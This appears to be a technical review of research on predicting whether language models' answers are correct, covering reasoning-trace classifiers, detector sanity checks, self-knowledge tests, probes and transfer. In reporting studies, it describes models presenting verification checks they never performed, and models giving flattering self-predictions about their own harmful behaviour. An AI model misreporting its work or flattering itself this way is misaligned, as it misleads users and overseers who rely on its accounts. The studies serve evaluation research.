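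| Questions | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 0.820, 0.846 | 0.665, 0.741 | 0.694, 0.695 |
| MedQA | 0.588, 0.572 | 0.552, 0.591 | 0.537, 0.554 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.610, 0.627 | 0.495, 0.581 | 0.560, 0.503 |

The signal was clearest in mathematics. In medicine and science, many scores were close to 0.55, only slightly better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues suggest that correctness in these subjects may depend more on whether the model has learned the relevant facts than on how it writes. A model that has learned a false claim about a drug can write it as fluently as a true one.

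The reward used in CoRA has three parts:

R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Q is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the reasoning supports that answer. T is a score that increases with C and Q but falls as the gap between them grows. The constants λ, γ and β weight each part. A right answer gets a larger reward when T is high, a wrong answer gets a larger penalty when the model is confident, and any confidence beyond what the reasoning supports adds a further penalty.

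The judge is another language model, which receives background knowledge but not the correct answer. It is meant to penalise reasoning such as the claim that bats lay eggs, which one model produced alongside a correct answer about swallows. But a high rating is not good evidence that an answer is right. After the training, the judge's average rating of Gemma's reasoning on medical questions rose from 81.5% to 94.5%, while Gemma's accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 55.6%.

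### Structure and length

Other classifiers could use the order of the steps. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, collected 15 models' solutions to 100 problems and had GPT-5 label each of the 410,991 sentences by its function, such as planning, exploring or verifying. After exploring an idea, models more often assessed their progress or analysed the problem again in correct solutions, while in wrong ones they tended to carry on calculating or stop too early. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, also report that the types of thinking in a reasoning chain correlate with correctness.

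Length is a much simpler feature and can be a very good predictor of whether an answer is right. According to *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on the mathematics benchmark AMC and between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. The average on MATH-500 was nearly the same for models with special training in reasoning (0.872) and models without it (0.878).

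Even so, length is a poor basis for judging a single answer. *U-Space* reports that the lengths of right and wrong chains overlapped so much that length is useful only in aggregate. Models also differ in how much they usually write, so a chain that is long for one model may be short for another.

Looking inside a model does not necessarily predict whether its answer is right any better than counting words does. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured how uncertain five small models were at each token of their reasoning. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in reasoning that led to correct answers. A logistic regression on the shape of this decline scored between 0.727 and 0.807 on school mathematics. On logic puzzles, it scored 0.799 for one model but only 0.519 for another.

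### Hard questions and wrong answers

A long, hesitant chain of thought may show only that a question is hard. In that case, length and hedging, like follow-up probabilities, could predict errors across a benchmark without giving any information about a particular attempt.

Whether this matters depends on how someone wants to use the forecast. If a teacher has time to check only 20 of 200 answers, it makes sense to start with the hardest questions. But if a model gives two different answers to the same question, 95 and 85, the question's difficulty doesn't help anyone choose between them.

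Difficulty accounts for some of the signal, since a classifier that used only the question scored 0.662 on LegalBench. Difficulty could also have a larger effect on the other benchmarks than the question-only scores of 0.50–0.64 suggest, because simple features of a question may be a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. The model's reasoning may reveal the difficulty more clearly.

It is better to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, as *Pinocchio* does. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a regression that adjusted for the question, the model and the length of the response. After these adjustments, wrong attempts at H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, contained about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. On a second set of problems, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

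Hedging can therefore give some information about correctness beyond the problem's difficulty, but other features were less consistent. More varied vocabulary was associated with wrong answers on the grid puzzles and right answers on the second set. Repeated phrases were more common in wrong attempts on the second set, but were not clearly related to correctness on the grid puzzles.

### Testing what a detector reads

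A hallucination detector may appear to evaluate reasoning when it relies mostly on the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by editing chains of thought in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Each response kept the right-or-wrong label earned by its original answer, so a detector that relied on the reasoning should have done about equally well after either edit.

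The researchers tested eight detectors on five models and four benchmarks, giving each detector ten responses to every question. The table shows the AUROC for three of the detectors, first after FORCE and then after REMOVE. NSN measures how much the ten responses agree in meaning, much like semantic entropy. RACE combines several signals, including whether the responses reason in similar ways and whether the reasoning fits the answer. TRACT is their own detector.

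| Benchmark and model | NSN | RACE | TRACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects, Gemma 3 27B | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science), Gemma 3 27B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.24, 0.59 | 0.74, 0.74 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.69, 0.70 |

RACE was supposed to evaluate reasoning, but its scores changed greatly with the final answer. On the science questions, FORCE made it rank wrong responses as more reliable than right ones. FORCE also made all the answers identical, so NSN scored exactly 0.50. NSN may still be good at finding wrong answers, since agreement between answers can be a useful sign of correctness, but its success is not evidence that the reasoning was informative.

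TRACT combines eleven simple features of a response without training on answers labelled right or wrong. A response looks more suspicious if its hedging increases towards the end, its steps become uneven in length, or it shares few words with the model's other responses to the same question. It looks less suspicious if it contains colons, which often introduce cases or lists.

Some of these cues mean different things in different styles of writing. A question in terse working may signal confusion, while in a long explanation it may only introduce the next point. TRACT therefore reduces the weight of its style-dependent features by a fraction

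α = exp(−(w − 28)² / 100)

where w is the average number of words per step. At 28 words α is 1, so these features have no effect, while at 10 words it is about 0.04 and they count almost fully.

TRACT's steady scores are weaker evidence than they seem. TRACT calculates its features without the steps that announce the answer, so neither edit could change its scores much. The answer may also remain in the working, since deleting "The answer is 95" leaves "36 + 59 = 95" in place. On MATH-500, the features that compare vocabulary across the ten responses scored 0.803 by themselves. Much of the signal there came from agreement between attempts, which someone with a single response could not use.

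Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks does not prove that a detector follows the logic of an argument. TRACT does not follow it, so changing one digit in a sum would barely move its score, although a careful reader could spot the mistake at once. A reader might overlook a gradual increase in hedging, which software can easily count. Human readers and classifiers could therefore complement each other, but these studies did not test them on the same texts.

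### Answers that do not come from the visible reasoning

Neither method can work well if the answer has little to do with the text. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found many such cases when they asked 205 models to count identical items in a row, such as "a, a, a, a". The models counted accurately up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The median measured limit was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

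The researchers retrieved chains of thought from 117 of the measurements in which reasoning was switched on, and classified all 697 that ended in failure. In 434 of them (62%), the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some chains described a method without carrying it out, some broke off, and some contradicted their own answer. In 57 cases, the model named a number before counting anything and then wrote checks that all agreed with it. One model, asked to count 37 items, answered 36 and claimed to have made several checks, but showed no counting.

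Some correct answers also lacked visible support. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's usual limit, 30 came without a completed count. In one of these, the model stopped counting at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was right. It may have worked out the total internally, much as other models made use of filler text, or it may have guessed correctly. The abandoned count gave a reader no good reason to accept the answer, although rejecting it would have been a mistake.

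Length also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Beyond the models' limits, the median chain had about 2,100 tokens when the answer was right and 2,700 when it was a wrong number. Chains that ended without a number had a median of 6,400 tokens, but a user can already see that those answers are missing.

The 62% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Counting identical items is unusually hard to do in writing, because a note such as "50 so far" doesn't show which item the model had reached. One model could count only 89 items but could follow a chain of about 300 links between named words, where it could write down its place at every step. Some services also show only a summary of the chain of thought, and the summary may have left out working that the model wrote. Dai and Fan also classified the texts with the help of a language model, which may have made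 some mistakes.

In the counting task, however, the appearance of the reasoning text was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Several models were usually right just below their limit and usually wrong just above it, but wrote the same kind of text in both cases. A reader would have had to count the items to tell which answers were correct.

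## Comparisons between a model's self-knowledge and an outsider's knowledge

Almost any model can tell that a long proof is harder than adding 36 and 59. If a model predicts its own errors only by recognizing hard questions, another model should be able to predict the same errors. Researchers test this by having models A and B each predict whether A's answers are right, then checking whether A predicts better.

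Each model must predict both its own results and the other's, because one model may be better at prediction in general. Suppose A predicts its own results with an AUROC of 0.75, and B predicts A's results with 0.72. If A also predicts B's results better than B does, A's lead is not evidence of self-knowledge. If B is better at predicting its own results, each model has an advantage on its own answers.

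### Predicting success from the question alone

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained each model on records of which questions a target model had answered correctly, then used its probability of "yes" as a forecast for new questions. Some predictors saw only the question, while others also saw the target's response. Each cell gives the accuracy of the forecasts, then their AUROC:

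| Whose answers | What the predictor saw | Llama predicting | Qwen predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | Question | 77.6%, 0.747 | 78.2%, 0.753 |
| Qwen's | Question | 82.8%, 0.732 | 83.1%, 0.763 |
| Llama's | Question and response | 80.7%, 0.788 | 84.4%, 0.875 |
| Qwen's | Question and response | 84.4%, 0.784 | 84.6%, 0.838 |

Qwen, given only the question, predicted whether Llama would answer correctly about as well as Llama itself did. The accuracies are weak evidence for this, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right and a predictor that always predicted "right" would have been equally accurate. The AUROCs were also nearly equal, and such a predictor could not have matched them.

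The figures are consistent with models having a small advantage on their own answers. Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.006 on Llama's answers but 0.031 on its own. In two other pairs of smaller models, the better forecaster's lead was also slightly larger on its own answers. These differences between leads are only 0.01–0.025, without margins of error, and the pattern reversed in the two pairs including Llama that Xiao and colleagues also tested with responses shown.

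When the predictors saw the response, Qwen judged Llama's answers much more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. Self-assessment is also at a disadvantage because a model with a false belief may give a wrong answer and then approve it for the same reason, whereas a model with different beliefs may object.

The results were similar without training. Among five small models judging one another's answers, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five, with AUROCs of 0.79–0.84. Self-prediction gave no consistent advantage. Mistral 7B ranked its own answers better than it ranked any other model's, but Gemma 3 4B ranked its own worse.

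Training on other models' results helped a model predict its own. Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.867 on its own answers after training on the results of eight models, compared with 0.835 after training on its own results alone. The larger training set may explain part of the gain. The predictors did learn some things about particular models, since hiding the target model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% in one version. This knowledge is specific to the model but not privileged, because anyone with a record of the model's results can learn its strengths and weaknesses.

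### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting, whose classifiers for reasoning text often beat models' own judgments, also compared those judgments across 20 models. They asked each model whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks, then looked for a common pattern in the "yes" and "no" replies.

Two models can judge difficulty identically and still give different replies. Suppose A says "yes" to the 80 easiest questions out of 100 and B to the 50 easiest. They disagree on 30 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.5. But A says "yes" to all 30, so the replies fit a single difficulty scale with a different threshold for each model. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the models' underlying scales agree and would be 1 in this example.

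Moran and Whiting turned SQuAD into a test of general knowledge by removing the reading passages. On this test, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. A common factor was also prominent on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, though less dominant. Mathematics and scientific programming did not fit a single scale, and the replies violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

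The shared confidence scale predicted only moderately well which questions models got right. On SQuAD, questions' positions on this scale correlated at 0.59 with their positions on a similar scale of performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all models agreed in their confidence or their success. Some fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation to explain.

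Moran and Whiting looked for self-knowledge beyond the shared scale by comparing models in pairs. They tested whether a model that said it could answer a question did better than one that said it couldn't. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

Even these small correlations can arise without self-knowledge. Model A might be right 90% of the time and usually predict that it will be right, while model B is right 40% of the time and usually predicts that it will be wrong. When their predictions differ, the confident model will tend to do better, even if neither can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting limited the comparison to models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

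The exception was pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and based their reply on the attempt. Their confidence was therefore informative about the problem, but an outsider could get similar information by attempting it too. Between two reasoning models, differences in confidence did not significantly predict which would do better.

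Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own forecast, based on 20 repeated judgments, with the average of one judgment from every model. The average predicted the model's success better in six of seven cases and nearly matched the model's own forecast in the seventh (AUROC 0.630 against 0.632). For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.622 for the model's own forecast and 0.750 for the average.

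This is good evidence that users should consult several models, but weaker evidence against self-knowledge. Averaging many forecasts cancels individual errors, so a crowd can beat a model that has some private information. The pairwise test is more direct, but it used a single "yes" or "no" from each model and could have missed finer differences in confidence.

### Questions on which models disagree

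If models A and B usually succeed on the same questions, B's private information about itself can be mistaken for outside information about A. Suppose B's internal state perfectly revealed whether B would be right, and A and B had the same result on 80 of 100 questions. A probe on B would then predict A's results with 80% accuracy without using any information from A.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using internal states from the end of each question, before any answer. One probe used the states of the model whose success it was predicting, and others used the states of different models. They trained all the probes on the full range of questions and restricted only the test to these disagreements.

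On the full test sets, probes on other models generally did as well as probes on the model itself. The models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so there was plenty of agreement for an outside probe to exploit. The table shows how much better or worse a model's own probe did than the best probe on another model, as a difference in AUROC averaged over layers:

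| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

In the main experiment, which excluded the 32B model, a model's own probe had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which would be consistent with a signal from memory retrieval. Whether a model can recall a film's release date depends on what it learned in training, whereas the difficulty of an equation depends mostly on the equation itself, which is available to any model.

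The advantage is small, and the probes that had it performed poorly. Ashuach and colleagues describe it as about 5%, meaning 5% of the distance to a perfect score, not a rise of 0.05 in AUROC. Their figures imply that Llama's own probe scored close to 0.5 on the TriviaQA disagreements, barely better than guessing.

The choice of questions also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In training, a sign that B will succeed is usually a sign that A will too, but on the disagreements it means that A will fail. An outside probe that learned to use this sign will therefore do worse than one that ignored it. This could exaggerate the gap, though it can't easily explain why the gap appeared only for factual questions. Even if this disadvantage did create the gap, B's state must still have contained something specific to B's success.

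The result is therefore modest evidence that a model has private information about factual recall. It concerns internal states, and the model's "yes" or "no" may not convey that information. It also does not undermine Xiao and colleagues' practical conclusion, because an outsider did about as well on the ordinary mix of questions.

### What internal states add to the outputs

A probe can predict errors well and still add little to what a developer could learn from the text. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much internal states added to a predictor that already used the available outputs. The predictor's inputs were the answer, its length and format, the text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated attempts. A logistic regression scored each group of inputs, and another combined the scores.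 The researchers then added a score from the model's internal state.

They tested this on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, models named the catalogue identifier for an attack technique or software weakness, and an error was an identifier that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors:

| Task and model | Outputs | Internal state | Both | Gain over outputs |
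|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

The internal state was best at detecting invented identifiers, but it also added least there. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier already scored 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement.

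The gain from Llama's internal state also depends on how much of the output is included in the comparison. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the original predictor received only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The text-based predictor counted words and short strings of characters, so a language model that used the explanation's meaning might have reduced the gain further.

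The remaining gain shows that the internal state held information that this particular predictor could not get from the outputs, but that information may not have been private to the model. The study did not test whether a probe on a different model, given the same question and answer, would have added as much.

### Two attempts at the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question also removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Each question gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin applied a probe to the model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

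Across questions, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Much of this lead disappeared when Kirin accounted for difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe scored 0.683, while the token probabilities combined with six facts about each question, such as its length and number of proof steps, scored 0.681. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the probe may have added nothing.

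However, when one attempt at a question was right and another was wrong, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64–83%). The token probabilities and question facts identified the right attempt only 52% of the time.

Outsiders could also detect the signal. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right attempt in 75% of the pairs, and a separate language model trained on the task did about as well. Kirin also found that right attempts usually stated their answer later than wrong ones. The probe succeeded on 76% of pairs where the wrong attempt finished first, but only 52% of the others. It may have detected early signs that the model would reach an answer quickly, which were also visible in the text.

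The result may not hold more widely. The probe picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on another version of the model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Comparing attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the explanation for a signal, but visible differences between the attempts could still explain it. To show that the signal is private to the model, researchers also need to compare it with what an outsider can learn from the same text.

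### Predicting decisions instead of correctness

In the explanation swap test by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models did. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the test concerned what a model would decide about a slightly different case, not whether its decision would be right.

An outsider who knows the right answer can judge whether a model is correct without knowing how it reached its answer. But to predict whether GPT-5.2 will say that an employee is about to resign, an outsider needs to know which details most influence GPT-5.2's answer. Knowing the employee's actual plans helps much less.

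A model can also predict its own behaviour in a way that doesn't help it judge whether its answers are correct. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict properties of their own responses did better than other models trained to predict the same properties. The models could have done this by self-simulation, which means working out the response they would give and then identifying the property from it. For example, a model that wrongly adds 36 and 59 to get 85 could correctly predict that its answer will end in 5 and be below 90, but the same calculation would give it no reason to suspect that 85 is wrong.

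The swap test's result is also compatible with Xiao and colleagues' because the measured effects are small. The advantage in the swap test was about half a percentage point to a little over one point of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tested their predictors on about 3,500 questions, which gives a single accuracy figure a typical chance error of about 0.7 points. Their test could easily have missed an advantage as small as the swap test's if self-knowledge had helped Llama predict its own correctness.

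Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that, without special training, models estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But a model may have an advantage over outsiders only because the outsiders differ from it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better, and that they predict themselves no better than this similarity would explain.

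Models' predictions about their general habits have contained much less information specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates across nine sets of tests. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. When the researchers asked it about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behaviour.

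The models behaved differently from one another, especially in tests of agents that had to follow a policy, so information specific to a model could have improved predictions of its behaviour. But asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

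Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one response may be present in the computation that produces it, while no single computation contains a habit that spans many situations. This would explain why a model might have an advantage over an outsider when it explains a decision it has just made, but not when it describes how it usually behaves.

Accurate predictions about a particular response don't prove private knowledge either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The training substantially improved the models' predictions, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Karvonen and colleagues call the task self-explanation, but they don't imply that it relies on privileged access to the model's internal state, and an outsider with the same training might have improved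 just as much. The distinction between correctness and decisions therefore removes the direct contradiction, but it doesn't show that models generally have private knowledge of their decisions.

### What would count as self-knowledge in a follow-up classifier

QueRE, the method that Sam and colleagues built from about 50 follow-up probabilities, predicts errors without having to show where its information comes from. To count as evidence of self-knowledge, a classifier of this kind would need to pass several further tests:

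- It beats an outsider with the same materials. Researchers would give model B the question and A's answer, ask B the same follow-up questions about A, and train an identical classifier on B's probabilities. B should be at least as capable as A, and the two classifiers should learn from the same marked answers.
- The advantage runs in both directions. A's replies should predict A's errors better than B's replies do, and B's replies should do better on B's errors.
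- It ranks right attempts above wrong ones at the same question. QueRE normally collects one answer per question, so researchers would have to sample several.
- It adds something to a strong reader of the text. A language model trained on the questions, answers and any visible reasoning would make a better comparison than word counts, which can miss the meaning of an explanation.
- It beats a close relative of A. If another model from the same family does equally well, similarity is enough to explain the result.

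Song and colleagues set an even stricter standard, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes as an advantage over any outside process that uses no more computing power. Someone with enough computing power for 50 follow-up questions could instead use it to make new attempts at the original question or to have a stronger model check the answer. A's replies would have to beat those methods too.

The result would depend on the questions. Factual questions on which models disagree are the most promising, because Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage in the models' internal states there. On school mathematics, QueRE scored 0.775 for GPT-3.5. If another model's replies scored 0.77, the forecast would be just as useful for finding errors, but there would no longer be a reason to call it self-knowledge.

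## Tests of transfer to new benchmarks and models

Developers can train a correctness predictor wherever someone has marked enough answers. They need one most where nobody has marked any, so they would like to train it in one place and use it in another. The new place can differ from the old one in several ways:

- **Dataset:** other questions of the same kind, such as a second set of factual questions.
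- **Task:** a different kind of work, such as programming instead of mathematics.
- **Model:** a larger version of the same model, or one from another developer.

Transfer can fail even when the predictor's inputs are informative in both domains. Suppose a model is more likely to answer "yes" to "Are you able to explain your answer?" after right answers in mathematics but after wrong answers in programming, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.30 respectively. A predictor trained on mathematics would tend to rank wrong programs above right ones, while one trained on programming would give the reply a negative weight and reach an AUROC of 0.70.

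A change of model can also upset the calibration without harming the ranking. If the new model says "yes" more readily to everything, all the forecasts shift and too many answers may clear a fixed threshold. Moran and Whiting found that a model's tendency to say "yes" is fairly stable. They measured how often each model said "yes" in five sets of questions about its own abilities, drawn from SQuAD and MATH, and the typical correlation between sets was about 0.5. Some comparisons paired sets from the same benchmark, which probably raised the figure.

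### QueRE on factual questions

Sam and colleagues tested QueRE, their predictor based on about 50 follow-up probabilities, without training it on any marked answers from the benchmark or model it was tested on. For the largest Llama 3 model, they trained it on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, then did the reverse. They also trained it on one size of Llama 3 and tested it on the next size up, using SQuAD both times. The last column gives the AUROC of a single follow-up probability, for the question "Do you think your answer is correct?"

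| Training → test | QueRE, transferred | QueRE, trained on the target | Single question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.798 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.793 | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.841 | 0.949 | 0.793 |
| Llama 8B → 70B | 0.830 | 0.894 | 0.782 |

QueRE kept between 74% and 88% of its lead over guessing, which is good transfer. The single question is a more demanding comparison because it needs no training. QueRE beat it by 0.10 when moving from SQuAD to Natural Questions and by about 0.05 when moving between models. It led by only 0.01 when moving from Natural Questions to SQuAD, so the other questions added almost nothing there. The paper reports no margins of error, and a difference as small as 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

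A linear classifier that used the model's internal state as input transferred much worse. It scored 0.71 on each dataset after training on that dataset, but 0.49 and 0.50 after training on the other one. Sam and colleagues attribute QueRE's better transfer partly to its small number of inputs. An internal state contains thousands of numbers, which gives a classifier many more ways to fit patterns specific to one dataset.

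Some of the paper's other comparisons are unreliable. It reports that self-consistency, a measure of agreement between ten attempts, has an AUROC of 0.833 on Natural Questions and 0.753 on SQuAD after transfer between datasets. The full results for the same model show only 0.629 and 0.528 without transfer. The higher figures match the paper's results for a different method, based on log probabilities, so someone may have copied the wrong column. The semantic entropy scores in the tests between models, which used SQuAD, also match the results for Natural Questions. QueRE scores higher than all these figures, but the size of its lead over self-consistency and semantic entropy is uncertain.

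The form of the answers may also have helped transfer. If both benchmarks marked wordy answers as wrong, a predictor that had learned to recognise such answers on one could transfer well to the other.

These experiments cover only question answering. QueRE's scores on mathematics and programming came from predictors trained on the same benchmark they were tested on, so they do not show that a predictor trained on mathematics could find faulty programs. The tests between models used only the Llama 3 family, so they do not show whether a predictor trained on Llama would work on GPT-4o-mini.

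### What the generalisation bounds cover

Sam and colleagues also calculate a mathematical guarantee of how accurate their predictors will be on new examples. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how far a predictor's performance on its training data can exceed its performance on fresh data. In simplified form, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(‖w‖² / 4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / (n − 1)]

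Here n is the number of training examples, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and σ sets how large the researchers expected the weights to be before they saw the data. The margin grows with the weights and shrinks with more examples. Suppose the term containing the weights equals 20 and δ is 0.01. With 1,000 examples the margin is about 0.20, so a predictor with a training error of 10% is guaranteed an accuracy of about 70%. With 5,000 examples the margin falls to 0.09 and the guarantee rises to about 81%.

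For the two larger Llama models, QueRE's guaranteed accuracy was 74% and 65% on Natural Questions and 81% and 76% on SQuAD. Predictors that used the model's internal state or its probabilities for the whole vocabulary had guarantees of only 45–60%. A guarantee below 50% is worthless because random guessing would do as well. On a hate speech recognition test, however, these predictors had better guarantees than QueRE.

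The guarantee covers new examples from the same source as the training data, but not a new benchmark or model, so the word "generalisation" can be misleading here.

The guarantee also requires the follow-up probabilities to be independent of the task data. The researchers must choose the questions before they look at the dataset, and the language model must not have been trained on it. Sam and colleagues say that developers can test for contamination, or avoid the problem by using datasets released after the model was trained. However, their main guarantees are for SQuAD and Natural Questions, published in 2016 and 2019. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its training data could have included both.

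### Predictors trained on many models' records

Xiao and colleagues tested transfer with a more powerful predictor, the version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on eight models' MMLU answers and results. They used this general predictor on two models it had no records for, and on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. The table compares it with a version of Qwen3-8B trained directly on each target:

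| Target | Predictor | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (new model) | Trained on target | 78.7% | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| | General | 80.0% | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (new model) | Trained on target | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | General | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |
| TriviaQA (new dataset) | Trained on target | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| | General | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
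| | General, recalibrated | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The general predictor matched or beat the specialised ones on both new models. Its larger training set may have helped, but this hardly matters to a developer, because records of older models already exist when a new model comes out.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict correctness transfers better to new models than to new datasets. This holds for calibration and accuracy, but the ranking of answers transferred fully to the TriviaQA dataset, with an AUROC equal to the specialised predictor's.

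They corrected the calibration with 5% of the TriviaQA records, about 700 graded answers. The method fits a smooth curve that maps the original forecasts to the observed share of correct answers. For example, if answers with forecasts near 0.9 are right 80% of the time, the curve changes 0.9 to 0.8. Accuracy also improves, because some forecasts move to the other side of 50%, but the AUROC stays the same.

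The general predictor probably transfers well between models because it checks answers against its own knowledge. When Xiao and colleagues showed predictors the option a model had chosen as well as the question, the general predictor's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points and the specialised ones' by 4. Such a check works the same way whichever model wrote the answer. It would help less on questions that are too hard for the predictor, and both benchmarks here mostly test knowledge. QueRE might behave differently across models or on hard questions, because its inputs come from the model that gave the answer.

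### Probes that see only the question

Predicting success before the model has written anything is a harder version of the problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open models to do this. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of a question, then averaged the states separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. The probe uses the direction from the average for wrong answers to the average for correct ones. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages.

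If each state had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction would then run along the first number, and the midpoint would be (2, 1). A question with the state (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is on the side of the right answers. The second number would not affect the score.

The researchers found each direction on TriviaQA and tested it on other questions. They compared it with a predictor that used only the question's text, also trained on TriviaQA, and with the confidence the model stated. Each cell gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models:

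| Test questions | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.499–0.913 |
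| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 0.503–0.598 |

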